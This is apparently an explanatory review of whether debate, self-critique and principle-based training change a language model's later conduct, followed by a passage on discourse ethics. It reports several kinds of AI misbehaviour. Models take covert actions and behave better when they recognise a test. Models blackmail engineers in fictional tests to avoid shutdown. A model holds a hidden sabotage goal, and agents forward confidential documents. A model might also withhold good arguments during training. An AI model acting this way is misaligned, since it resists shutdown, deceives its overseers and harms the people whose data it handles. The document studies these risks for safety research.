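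This experiment is the clearest evidence that arguing for a position can shift a model's later statements towards it. The researchers chose which side each essay took, so the side can't have reflected what GPT-4o already thought of Putin, and a control group answered the same questions after writing about something else. However, the experiment measured only attitude ratings. The equivalent for the office assistant would be to write an essay against reading private mail and then rate how wrong it is to read it, which wouldn't test whether the assistant then leaves the mail unread.

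### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Lehr and colleagues accept that part of the shift may be what they call a context-window effect, in which favourable text makes further favourable text more likely. They argue that this can't explain why choice made the shift larger, and conclude that GPT-4o shows a functional analogue of a human self.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that the context window is not a rival hypothesis, because every prompt affects a language model through it. The offer of a choice is also text in the prompt, and small changes of wording can alter a model's output in unexpected ways. In the preprint of their commentary, they also report that an essay's slant shifted GPT-4o's ratings whether or not the model had written the essay. If so, reading a favourable essay is enough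 to produce at least some of the shift.

In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and they present new data that they say invalidate the evidence against them. For a manager who wants to know whether a debate will change the assistant's conduct, the argument over selfhood matters less than whether authorship has an effect. The manager can use an effect of choice without knowing what explains it, but the role of authorship determines whether the manager should look at the side the assistant argued or at everything it read.

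An older experiment supports the idea that reading arguments matters. In Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024), *Bias in the Mirror*, two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a political or factual claim, and a third copy rated its agreement with the claim from −10 to 10 before and after reading the debate. Across the models and prompting languages, the average shift after a fair debate ranged from 0.28 to 8.82 points. In 11 of 14 cases, it was larger than the ordinary spread of the model's answers to the same question. The third copy took no part in the debate, so the shift can only have come from what it read.

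It is also unclear how general the induced-compliance effect is. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) simulated several classic experiments with Gemma 2, an open model. In one, a character spends half an hour turning pegs on a board and then receives a small payment for telling the next participant that the task was enjoyable. The plain model showed no attitude change in any experiment. The effect appeared only when the researchers added reasoning steps drawn from psychological theories, and they had to adjust the scenes by hand to get stable results. In the version based on cognitive dissonance, the character looks for conflicts between its attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, chooses a way to resolve them and writes it into its memory. Later steps read that memory, so the effect again passes through text.

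Gemma was playing invented people in a story, while GPT-4o was answering as itself, so this was not a direct replication. It still suggests that a model won't necessarily come to agree with what it has just said.

### Committees that keep their answers

Newer models have shifted much less in debates about opinions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three models discuss 50 questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Some committees consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some of three related GPT-5.6 models, and some of Terra with two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Every member first answered alone. In each later turn, it wrote a reply and recorded both how far it agreed with the message it was answering and its current answer to the original question.

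Members ended with their initial answer in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the committee. The agreement they reported varied far more. When told to look for common ground, they reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies. When told to stress-test each other's positions, this fell to between 9.5% and 19.3%. A judge from a different model family, which saw only the messages, mostly confirmed the reported levels, so the instruction had changed the arguments as well as the reported agreement. If the office assistant attacks a colleague's case for privacy after being told to stress-test it, the attack is poor evidence that the assistant has given up its own view of private mail.

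Concessions were much more informative than combative language about whether a member changed its answer. In the two-member debates, members that strongly agreed with a peer's pushback switched their answer every time in committees of identical models and in committees of related models, and 55% of the time in mixed committees. Members that kept disagreeing switched at most 3.1% of the time. Each of the three strong-agreement figures rests on 20 turns or fewer, and members wrote the concession and the new answer in the same reply, so we would expect the two to match.

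Qian also measured how much probability the open-weight models gave to each answer. Before the debate, Qwen saw only the question and gave 45.9% to the answer it then chose. At its next turn, with its own answer in the context, it gave that answer 93.0%. For Inkling, the figure rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes these jumps to the models having stated an answer at all. They are strong evidence that a recorded position makes a model more likely to repeat that position next, and so harder for an opponent to persuade.

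Qian separately asked the same two models to rate their own earlier reasoning from 1 to 7, once after the peer's argument and once after neutral filler of about the same length. When the two sides still disagreed, Qwen's rating was 5.81 after the argument, compared with 6.74 after the filler, while Inkling's was nearly the same in both cases. The argument made Qwen rate its reasoning lower but didn't change its answer. Similarly, the assistant might concede that travel receipts are a slow source and still refuse to open the mailbox.

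In debates over moral blame, how readily GPT-4.1 changed its verdicts depended on whether the models answered simultaneously or in turn. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated who was at fault in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When all three gave their verdicts at the same time in each round, GPT-4.1 revised between 0.6% and 3.1% of its verdicts, while the other two revised between 28% and 41%. When they spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 was among the more conforming models, along with Gemini, and the order of speaking strongly affected the verdicts.

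Qwen's jump from 45.9% to 93.0% suggests a possible reason. In a simultaneous debate, every model states a verdict before it reads anyone else's. A model that speaks second has only the first speaker's verdict in its context, so it has no earlier verdict of its own to repeat.

### Why the results differ

In Geng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 gave up more than half of its positions, while the GPT-5.6 models in Qian's committees kept nearly all of theirs. The choice of questions explains part of this difference. Geng and colleagues kept only items on which the two models disagreed. Qian selected questions without regard to disagreement, and even without an instruction about tone, members strongly agreed with 64.7% to 92.4% of the messages they answered. If only one comparison in six began with a real disagreement, and members then changed position as often as GPT-5 did, the overall rate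 of change would be about 9%, not far above the 3.4% to 7.8% that Qian found.

But Qian also ran debates in which one member had a private instruction to oppose whatever the other had just said. The proportion of recipients reporting disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, yet only 7.7% of them changed their answer, against 6.4% in the ordinary debates. A lack of opposition can't explain that. These recipients faced only one forced reply, though, and a model that argues because it has to may do so less persuasively than one that disagrees from the start. (Since the figures concern the recipients, they don't show whether arguing the opposite side moved the member that received the instruction.)

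How each study recorded answers probably also contributed. In Qian's study, members saw everyone's initial answers throughout the debate and recorded their current answer in the same turn as their reply. Geng and colleagues asked their question again after the discussion. Repeating a question gives a model a chance to reconsider, and may even suggest that its first answer was wrong. A member that records its answer while defending it has much less reason to change it.

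The models also came from different makers and were about a year apart in development. An opponent's habits may matter as much as a model's own. Geng and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the safety requests and then persuaded its partner that they might be harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes may reflect Claude's caution more than how easily GPT-5 gives way. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and the 54.7% and the 96.6% shouldn't be read as two measurements of the same thing.

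### Separating the effects

To test whether arguing against reading mail makes the assistant less likely to read it, an experimenter has to separate the effect of arguing from the effects of being asked twice, having more text in the context, and reading the arguments.

Researchers can separate the effects of arguing from the effects of reading more easily in language models than in people. A person who has given a speech remembers giving it, but a model with fixed parameters has only the text. If an experimenter pastes in a transcript with the same words and speaker labels, the model receives exactly the input it would have received had it taken part, leaving aside any private reasoning, which some systems keep and others discard. Having argued for a side can therefore affect what the model does next only through the words it contributed and the labels that mark them as its own.

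The experimenter can test the labels directly. Two copies of the assistant debate whether it may read private mail, and the experimenter saves the transcript. In some runs, the labels mark the speeches for privacy as the assistant's own. In others they mark the speeches against it, and in others they attribute both sides to strangers. The words are identical in all of these runs. Each run ends with the request for the travel dates and access to a simulated mailbox. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

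| What comes before the request | Runs in which the assistant opens the mailbox, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 |
| The question whether it may read private mail, with its own one-line answer | 34 |
| Unrelated text as long as the debate | 38 |
| The debate, between strangers | 28 |
| The same debate, with the privacy speeches labelled as the assistant's | 22 |
| The same debate, with the opposing speeches labelled as the assistant's | 33 |

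Here the extra text accounts for 2 runs and the content of the debate for another 10. The side the assistant appears to have argued accounts for a difference of 11, between 22 and 33, which is the same-context carry-over the manager is looking for. With fewer conditions, this effect would be easy to misjudge. A debate between strangers removed 12 openings, so comparing only the first row with the fifth would wrongly credit the assistant's advocacy with removing all 18. Looking only at the last row could also lead someone to conclude, mistakenly, that arguing against privacy made the assistant more respectful of it.

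The second row is included because a plain answer may also act as a commitment. The other runs should not ask the assistant for its position beforehand, since the answer would stay in the context and might commit it to that position, as Qwen's did. The experiment would also need many topics and several transcripts for each, because otherwise one unusually good speech could decide the result.

These runs measure the effect of the labels when the wording is held constant. To test the effect of a model writing its own case, the experimenter would also need to assign the assistant a side at random, have it argue that side live, and then give it the task. If the gap between the two sides were much wider than 11, the difference would have to come from the wording, perhaps because a model continues arguments in its own phrasing especially readily.

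### When the transcript is gone

Geng and colleagues measured changes immediately after the discussion and left open how long they last. Within a session, the debate's influence may fade as the assistant does other work. An experimenter could test this by giving the assistant a few hours of work on invoices and meeting notes between the debate and the request for the travel dates.

A new session with the same parameters and no transcript is unaffected by the debate, so it can test only whether the position the model reached predicts its behaviour. None of the experiments on debates and essays described here gave a model a task in a new session and compared the result with the position it had reached. A researcher could do this by having the assistant debate a hundred office questions, on subjects such as mail, medical records and location data, and choose its own side on each. She would record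 which positions it still held at the end, then set it a matching task for each question in a new session. Finally, she would check whether those positions predicted in which tasks it held back, and did so better than its one-line answers to the same questions, collected separately.

Many assistants now carry notes from one session to the next, so a third condition could test the effect of those notes. In these runs, the assistant would start the new session with whatever it had chosen to write down after the debate. The wording of the note might matter a good deal. "Private mail is off limits" reads as a rule, while "I was given the privacy side today" gives the assistant little reason to avoid reading private mail in the next session.

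## Whether training on critiques and debates changes conduct

Training a model on its debates or self-critiques changes its parameters, so the training can affect the model's behaviour in later sessions even when it has no transcript or notes. For example, an office assistant trained on a thousand critiques of intrusive plans might avoid opening a colleague's mailbox even if nobody mentions privacy. Whether training has this effect depends on which parts of the dialogue the developers train on and what they reward.

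### From critique to revised answer

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used a short list of written principles, instead of human labels of harm, to train a chat assistant to be harmless. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi.

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers the user. It recommends an app (an invented one) for logging in to the neighbour's network.
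2. A further prompt asks what is harmful, unethical or illegal about that answer. The model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. Another prompt asks for a rewritten answer, and the model now advises against the hack. It goes through four rounds of critique and revision, each under a principle picked at random from a set of 16.
4. The developers take a model that has so far only learned to continue text. They fine-tune it on the original questions paired with the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers.
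5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle.
6. A preference model learns to predict these picks. Its scores become the reward in reinforcement learning, where the assistant learns to give answers that score well.

The new assistant never trains on the critiques. At step 4 it trains on a question about wifi followed by the advice against hacking, as if that had been the first reply. The critique can affect the assistant only by improving the revision.

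To measure the effect of critiques, Bai and colleagues skipped the critique step and asked for a revision straight away. For small models, revisions that followed a critique scored better on harmlessness, but for large models there was no noticeable difference. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. So anyone predicting what the trained assistant will do should probably look at the revisions rather than the critiques.

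Written reasoning had a clearer effect at step 5. When the judging model reasoned in writing before picking an answer, it typically committed to one option, with probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Assistants trained on these picks learned to give more extreme responses, so Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

Crowdworkers who chatted with the finished assistants found them significantly more harmless than assistants trained on human feedback, so the training had changed the models' behaviour in new conversations. But an agent that refuses every request for help with hacking can still open a mailbox on its own initiative when asked for travel dates, because that request is harmless in itself. Tests of written replies can't detect such actions. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which applied a variant of the method to the open model Mistral-7B, also relied on written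 replies and standard tests of knowledge and social bias.

### Why a critique can be better than the conduct it criticises

Self-critique is useful for training only if the model judges better than it acts. This is plausible because recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it. For example, it is easier to notice that a seating plan puts two feuding cousins side by side than to draw up a plan that suits every guest.

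Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared three abilities by the quality of the answers they lead to:

- **Generation:** the model writes one answer.
- **Discrimination:** the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique:** the model writes two answers and criticises both. The answer with the less serious flaw, in a person's judgement of the critiques, is kept.

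Suppose a model writes a good summary 60% of the time. If it could always pick the better of two attempts, it would get a good one 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). Suppose that picking with its own ratings gets a good one 78% of the time, and picking with its critiques 72%. Critiques then improve on a single attempt by 12 points but fall 6 points short of ratings, which suggests that the model can detect some flaws without being able to explain them.

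In the experiments, both discrimination and critique beat generation wherever the models could do the task at all. Discrimination beat critique on summaries and a logic puzzle, but critique did better on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, larger models did not close the gap between discrimination and critique.

Self-critique is useful for training because the assistant is better at critiquing than generating, but this also makes its critiques too optimistic as forecasts. Its next plan will often fall short of its last critique. Something similar seems to happen with tools. In *CRITICTOOL*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o recovered from only 17% to 54% of errors in four tool-use benchmarks, but was right 79% of the time when asked whether a given tool call contained an error. The two tests used different cases, so these figures give only a rough idea of the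 gap.

However, opening the mailbox is a quick way to find the travel dates, and the assistant may already know that it is intrusive, so this isn't a failure of skill. A better critique would not stop the assistant from opening the mailbox, but training on the revised plan might.

### Judging the same failure as actor and as observer

A model's critique may also depend on whose conduct it thinks it is judging. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character, which psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, looked for the same pattern in language models. In their opening example, a program times out, and the agent that ran it blames the server while the agent reviewing the work blames the code.

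GPT-5.1 wrote 200 logs of failures with no clear culprit. Half involved a human user and an agent, and half involved two agents, one planning and one carrying out the plan. Each model read every log twice, prompted once as the agent that had failed and once as an auditor of that agent, and decided each time whether the fault lay with the agent or outside it. The table shows how many of the 100 logs of each kind received a different verdict when the role changed.

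| Model | Two agents: more lenient as actor | Two agents: more lenient as observer | Two agents: total changed | Human and agent: total changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 3 | 26 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 10 | 33 | 23 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 5 | 28 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 8 | 39 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 3 | 32 | 33 |
| QwQ-32B | 25 | 4 | 29 | 21 |

Every model was more often lenient as the actor, by 13 to 26 logs in the cases with two agents. If the models had only been answering inconsistently, we would expect about as many changes in each direction. The effect was weaker when a human was involved. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in 94 of those 100 logs whichever role it had.

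The office assistant might therefore condemn another agent for opening a mailbox, but blame the manager's hurried instructions when it reviews its own log. Training it on such self-critiques could teach it to make excuses. The wording of the critique prompt may help prevent this. In the wifi example, the model was asked what was wrong with "the assistant's last response", which put it in something like an observer's position. That might also be one reason its critiques were often overstated.

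The benchmark used invented failures and assigned roles by prompt, so no model was judging anything it had really done. The study shows that a model's verdict can depend on its role, but it can't show whether the harsher or the more lenient verdict better predicts how the model would act.

### What debate training rewards

Developers can also train a model on its debates, usually by rewarding it for winning. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did this with a version of Llama 3 8B in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Two copies debated in much the same format as in Khan and colleagues' experiments, with one arguing for the right answer, the other for a wrong one, and the story hidden from the judge. At each turn, the copy in training wrote two alternative speeches for its side, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge was a fine-tuned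 GPT-4 Turbo, and the reward for a speech was the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate.

A formula turned the two rewards into a target for training:

target preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two speeches. If the first speech leaves the judge 70% confident in the debater's answer and the second 40%, the target is 0.89, so training pushes the model strongly towards the first. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is true, so a debater that leaves the judge 70% confident gets the same reward whether its answer is right or wrong.

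The training made the debates more informative. The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this stage, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The speeches contained 96% more words quoted from the story. When Arnesen and colleagues instead trained a lone consultant, it used fewer quotations and the judge's accuracy did not improve.

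However, the judge was about as accurate after two rounds of speeches as after one, when neither side had been able to reply. There was little evidence that rebuttals affected the verdicts. The original case for debate relied on opponents exposing each other's lies, but here the benefit seems to have come mainly from the judge seeing evidence for both sides.

A better training method might make honest argument the only way to win a debate, but the model wouldn't necessarily act honestly as a result. Honesty in a debate depends on whether the model's statements are true, and an assistant can act, for example by opening a mailbox, without stating anything.

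The debater also trains with an opponent that can expose its lies. It may learn to avoid lying altogether, or only to avoid lies that an opponent would catch. Its speeches in training would be the same either way, and its behaviour would differ only when nobody is checking. Supporters of debate can reasonably hope that a general habit of honesty is easier to learn than predicting what an opponent will notice, but that depends on how training generalises, and the judge's accuracy is not evidence for it.

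### A safety case that needs the training to continue

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what developers would have to show before relying on debate training. A safety case argues step by step, from evidence, that people can safely use a given system for a given purpose. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and then sends back a report. The argument has four main claims:

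1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate will not drift above a set limit once the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues propose continuing debate training to guard against drift, because honesty learned in debate may not last. The tasks may change, or the agent may only have pretended to be aligned during training. Debates would continue to assess the agent's answers and actions, including whether an action is the right next step for the research, and the developer would regularly retrain the agent on the results. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, a trained system could answer without debate.

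Continued training helps only if errors do little damage before the next update. If each decision can do at most ρ damage and the agent makes k decisions between updates, the damage before the next update is at most ρk. For example, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions between updates, each of which can waste at most a minute, can waste at most about 17 hours of work. But if a single decision can expose somebody's private correspondence, retraining comes too late to prevent the harm. Buhl and colleagues accept that this part of the argument fails when a few errors can cause great harm.

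The office assistant falls outside the sketch for another reason. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers and excludes questions that involve value judgements, such as whether to read a colleague's mail. Even for research agents, Buhl and colleagues don't think a strong argument of this kind is possible yet. One obstacle is that a model might avoid certain good arguments during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, and nobody has a reliable way to rule this out.

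*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for giving too little attention to risks over a system's whole life. Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training, which partly answers that criticism, but a developer who stopped the training would lose the support for the claim about drift.

### Training on stated principles

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained o3 and o4-mini to read a set of principles and reason from them before acting, a method called deliberative alignment. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives a shortened version of the principles. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, to refuse when it cannot comply, and to reject rationalisations such as appeals to the greater good.

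Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) measured how often models took covert actions, meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted task-relevant information. Its 26 evaluations covered more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built separately from the training environments. The paper reports the following rates.

| | o3 before training | o3 after | o4-mini before training | o4-mini after |
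|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

This is strong evidence that training a model to reason from stated principles can change what it does in unfamiliar tasks. The main doubt comes from the second row, because models behave better when they think they are being tested. o3 took covert actions more often when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted such thoughts.

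Mentions of testing probably don't account for the whole drop. If every run in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have been covert, its covert rate would be about 4.9%, still well below 13%. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7%. However, models may also recognise tests without mentioning them.

In conversations resembling real use of ChatGPT, where a model might claim to have fixed code that it hadn't fixed, the training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. This is useful, but far smaller than the thirtyfold reduction in the other evaluations. OpenAI warns that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. It does not fully understand why the reduction was not larger, but mentions models recognising tests as one possible factor.

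Models that recited a principle did not always follow it. In rare cases the trained models reasoned about the principles and still acted covertly, and in a few they misrepresented a principle or made up a new one. The researchers also gave a copy of o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor and then trained it on the principles. It mostly followed them afterwards, but with further probing the researchers found cases in which it broke them to pursue the goal.

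Later training can also weaken the effect. After additional training on skills such as coding, o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and Apollo Research observed that the model then treated the principles slightly more as suggestions. A company that trained its assistant to respect privacy would need to test it again after a later update.

The models did not choose these principles or defend them against an opponent, so they resemble debaters who were assigned a side. The published rates compare each model before and after the whole training, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning about principles rather than from practising good behaviour.

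### Separating reasons from actions

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, comes closer to making that distinction. It follows up earlier tests in which models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. The main figures here come from websites that summarised the work, so they may contain errors. According to Claw Times, Anthropic trained a small Claude model on responses in which the model did not misbehave in this way, and the blackmail rate fell from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote those responses to include deliberation about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%.

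If these figures are right, training on good actions alone lowered the rate by 7 points, and training on the same actions with reasons lowered it by 19. But the deliberation was not a critique of an earlier plan, and no opponent challenged it. The rewritten responses may also have been longer or better in other ways, and the training prompts closely resembled the test.

A second result is more relevant to debate. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas did as much good as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test. In those conversations, the assistant was discussing what someone else should do, much as a debater does, and the training apparently affected its own behaviour. Anthropic also trained on documents, including fictional stories and discussions of who Claude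 is. CalcSnippets (2026) reports that blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after training on a large constitutional dataset, but the starting rate was too different to compare this with the other results.

A model trained on principles can improve at refusing harmful requests and still mishandle private information as an agent. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examined versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b trained to have a particular character, based on assigned rules, bare rules or rules grounded in values. After reinforcement learning, all the trained versions refused one request that the original model had answered harmfully. In an agentic test, however, the versions with assigned and bare rules forwarded confidential documents to an outside address, which the original model declined to do on the same prompt. These are single examples and don't show how often this happens.

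The same study found subtle misalignment in 1.0% of the original model's answers, compared with 15.0% for the version with assigned rules, 32.5% with bare rules and 40.5% with value-grounded rules. Some of the answers counted as misaligned were tagged as politically sensitive, which is not necessarily a fault. Still, the rate was highest when the rules came with values, so adding reasons doesn't always help.

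Li and colleagues trained a model on something closer to a debate with itself. The model, Qwen3-4B, first wrote the reaction its role suggested, then challenged it against the evidence, and finally settled on a cause and a next step. The reward combined three scores:

reward = format + 2 × correct cause + 4 × correct answer

On financial questions, the trained model's answers scored 72.1, against 62.0 for the original model. The score was 69.5 without the reward for finding the correct cause, and 68.3 without the reward for correct answers. All of these trained versions had learned from the written arguments, so comparing them shows what the rewards contributed. Measuring the effect of the arguments would require a version trained on the same answers without the arguments.

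### The missing comparison

A brief search found no 2026 study that isolates what a critique adds to an agent's later conduct. To run one, researchers could collect cases in which the office assistant planned something intrusive with medical records or location data, criticised the plan and revised it. They would train identical copies of the assistant on different parts of this material and give each copy the mailbox task in a new session. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

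| What the copy trained on | Runs in which it opens the mailbox, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 40 |
| Revised actions | 27 |
| Revised actions, with unrelated text as long as the critiques | 26 |
| Revised actions, with their critiques | 14 |
| Critiques alone | 35 |

Here, adding the critiques prevents 12 more openings than the revised actions and the extra text do. Training on the critiques alone prevents only 5, so they would work mainly by explaining an action that the assistant also learns to take. Every copy that trains on revised actions must train on the same ones. Otherwise, if the critiques only led to better revisions, the benefit of those revisions could be mistaken for an effect of training on the critiques.

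Training may have prevented the 12 openings in one of two ways. The assistant may have learned to write a critique before it acts, and that text then steers it as a debate transcript in its context might. Or the training may have changed which action it takes even without a critique. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by repeating the test without letting the assistant write anything before acting. If the figure rose from 14 to about 26, the benefit would depend on the assistant writing a critique each time, and a company that turned off this reasoning to save money would lose the benefit.

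For debates, researchers could randomly assign identical copies of a model to be rewarded for winning arguments either for or against reading private mail. If the copies trained to argue against it then opened the mailbox less often in new sessions than the others, training on the assigned side must have affected their conduct. The model that Arnesen and colleagues trained could not be used for this test, because it practised both sides of every question.

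## Whether the norms of argument bind conduct outside it

At a staff meeting, Anna argues that nobody should open a colleague's private letters. Ben argues that it is acceptable when the work is urgent. That afternoon, each of them spends a few minutes alone in their colleague Clara's office, where a letter from her brother lies on the desk. It probably gives the dates she was travelling, which both of them need to know.

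If Anna opens the letter, Ben can hold her to what she said at the meeting. He made no such commitment himself. But some philosophers argue that Anna and Ben both accepted certain norms just by arguing, although neither asserted these norms and neither speaker's commitment store contains them. For example, each had to listen to objections and answer them with reasons instead of threats. These are discourse-internal norms, which people must follow to count as taking part in argument. Philosophers disagree about whether such norms still bind Anna and Ben once they are in Clara's office.

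### What everyone who argues has accepted

The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel wanted a foundation for ethics that nobody could reject by argument. In an essay in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy*, edited by Benhabib and Dallmayr (1990), he looks for it in what people must take for granted whenever they argue. His reasoning has roughly seven steps:

1. Someone who argues seriously for a claim holds that it is valid, meaning that other people have good reason to accept it too.
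2. It isn't enough for the people in the room to accept the claim. It has to withstand objections from anyone who can argue.
3. Serious arguers therefore accept that everyone who can argue has an equal right to raise objections, and that only reasons should settle the matter.
4. Someone who argues against this norm relies on it in doing so, which is a performative contradiction.
5. Someone who only asks whether the norm is binding has already begun to argue.
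6. So nobody can dispute the norm by argument without having accepted it.
7. Argument is the only way to justify a disputed claim of any kind, including a claim about how people should act. The norm therefore applies to conflicts over conduct as well.

Apel calls the people in step 2 the ideal communication community. This community never actually assembles, but speakers appeal to it whenever they claim that something is true and not just accepted by the people present.

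Kettner (2017), in *Argumentative Discourse*, defends a revised version of Apel's view and considers a claim that illustrates step 4, that people may assert whatever serves their interests. Suppose Ben makes this claim at the meeting. He offers it as true and wants Anna to believe it for good reasons. But if he is right, he is allowed to say it simply because it suits him, even if he has no reasons for it. Anna can't take him to be right and also treat his statement as a serious attempt to convince her.

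The sentence contains no contradiction, and Ben could think it privately without difficulty. The conflict arises only when he asserts it in an argument. Similarly, "I am silent" is often true, but it is false whenever someone says it aloud.

Apel's examples include a speaker who asserts that he doesn't exist and another who asserts that he has no obligation to recognise all possible participants in argument as having equal rights. The second matters more for ethics, but its contradiction is harder to see. Ben might listen carefully to Anna's objections and still insist that he does so out of courtesy and doesn't owe it to her.

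Kettner's account suggests that if arguers were free to discount one another, they could make any conflict of reasons disappear by discounting whoever raised it. Ben's claim would then have survived only the objections he chose to hear. This is a good reply to Ben as long as he says his claim is justified, but it has no force if he only wants to get his way.

Critics also doubted that any principle could have a final justification. The philosopher Hans Albert argued that every attempt fails in one of three ways: it never ends because each reason needs another, it argues in a circle, or it stops at a principle it asserts without a reason. Apel accepts this for justifications that derive one statement from another. But he thinks we should expect a circle when a principle is so basic that every argument already relies on it. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*, also by Kettner, summarises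 Apel's test. A claim has a final justification if arguing against it leads to a performative contradiction and deducing it from something else begs the question.

Another objection, from the philosopher Barry Stroud, is that arguments of this type may show only that we have to accept a principle, not that it is valid. Kettner replies that people construct rational validity through argument. If nobody can doubt a norm without acknowledging it, he sees no difference between its being valid for us and its being valid. This answer will not satisfy people who think moral truths hold independently of any discussion.

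### From rules of discussion to a moral principle

Jürgen Habermas, who developed discourse ethics alongside Apel, makes a more cautious claim. He thinks that philosophers can reconstruct the rules people follow when they argue, but that such reconstructions may turn out to be wrong. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* gives his rules in this form:

- Nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be excluded.
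- Everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute.
- Participants must mean what they say.
- Nothing may compel anyone to say yes or no except the better reasons.

These rules govern a discussion and contain nothing about letters. To derive a moral principle from them, Habermas adds a premise about what the participants are discussing. They know what it means to justify a norm of action. From the rules and this premise together, he derives a principle of universalisation, usually called U:

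A norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the consequences and side effects that generally following it would foreseeably have for each person's interests.

The derivation rests roughly on the idea that justifying a norm means giving the people it affects good reasons to accept it. On this view, when all of them may speak, describe their needs and refuse without pressure, a norm will survive only if each of them could agree to live with its consequences.

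Ben's norm is that staff may open one another's private letters when work is urgent. Suppose everyone at the meeting votes for it, including Clara, who would like to read Ben's letters. The vote doesn't show that the norm is valid, because the norm also affects people who write to the staff, who had no vote. Clara's brother may have written to her about an illness he wanted only her to know about. If he could not reasonably accept the norm, it fails under U. A narrower norm that allowed someone to open a letter to save a life might pass.

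Apel makes the same point with a harsher example. Rival drug traffickers can negotiate an agreement that suits all of them but may do terrible harm to other people. Bargainers need to satisfy only those whose cooperation they want, whereas a moral justification has to consider everyone affected. Apel also notes that a bargainer may keep the agreement only until he can break it without punishment, even if he wants everyone else to obey the law.

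Habermas's derivation of the universalization principle (U) is weakest at its extra premise, which concerns what it means to justify a norm. If justifying a norm only means giving people reasons to accept it, U doesn't follow, because people might accept an unequal norm on religious or traditional grounds without considering everyone's interests. U follows easily if justifying a norm means showing that it is equally good for everyone, but then the premise already contains most of the conclusion. Habermas only sketches the derivation, so his readers still disagree about whether some interpretation of the premise avoids both problems.

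Even if the derivation were sound, Anna could not use it to settle the matter in Clara's office. In his introduction to Habermas (1990), *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action*, Thomas McCarthy stresses that people have to test norms in real discussion. Anna can imagine what Clara's brother would say, but he might object to something she hasn't thought of. Habermas's principle tells people how to justify a general norm together, but they still need judgement when they have to decide quickly and alone.

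### A rule that may lapse when the discussion ends

The scope objection is that the norms of argument may be unavoidable while people argue but lapse when they stop, as the rules of chess do when a game ends. A player must not move a bishop straight down the board during a game, but she can move it however she likes when she packs it away.

The nature of a performative contradiction supports this objection. Someone who says "I am silent" stops contradicting himself when he stops speaking. Ben can't consistently argue that nobody owes anybody a hearing, but if he silently opens Clara's letter, he asserts nothing that his act could contradict. The objection would apply to step 7 of Apel's argument even if steps 1 to 6 were all correct.

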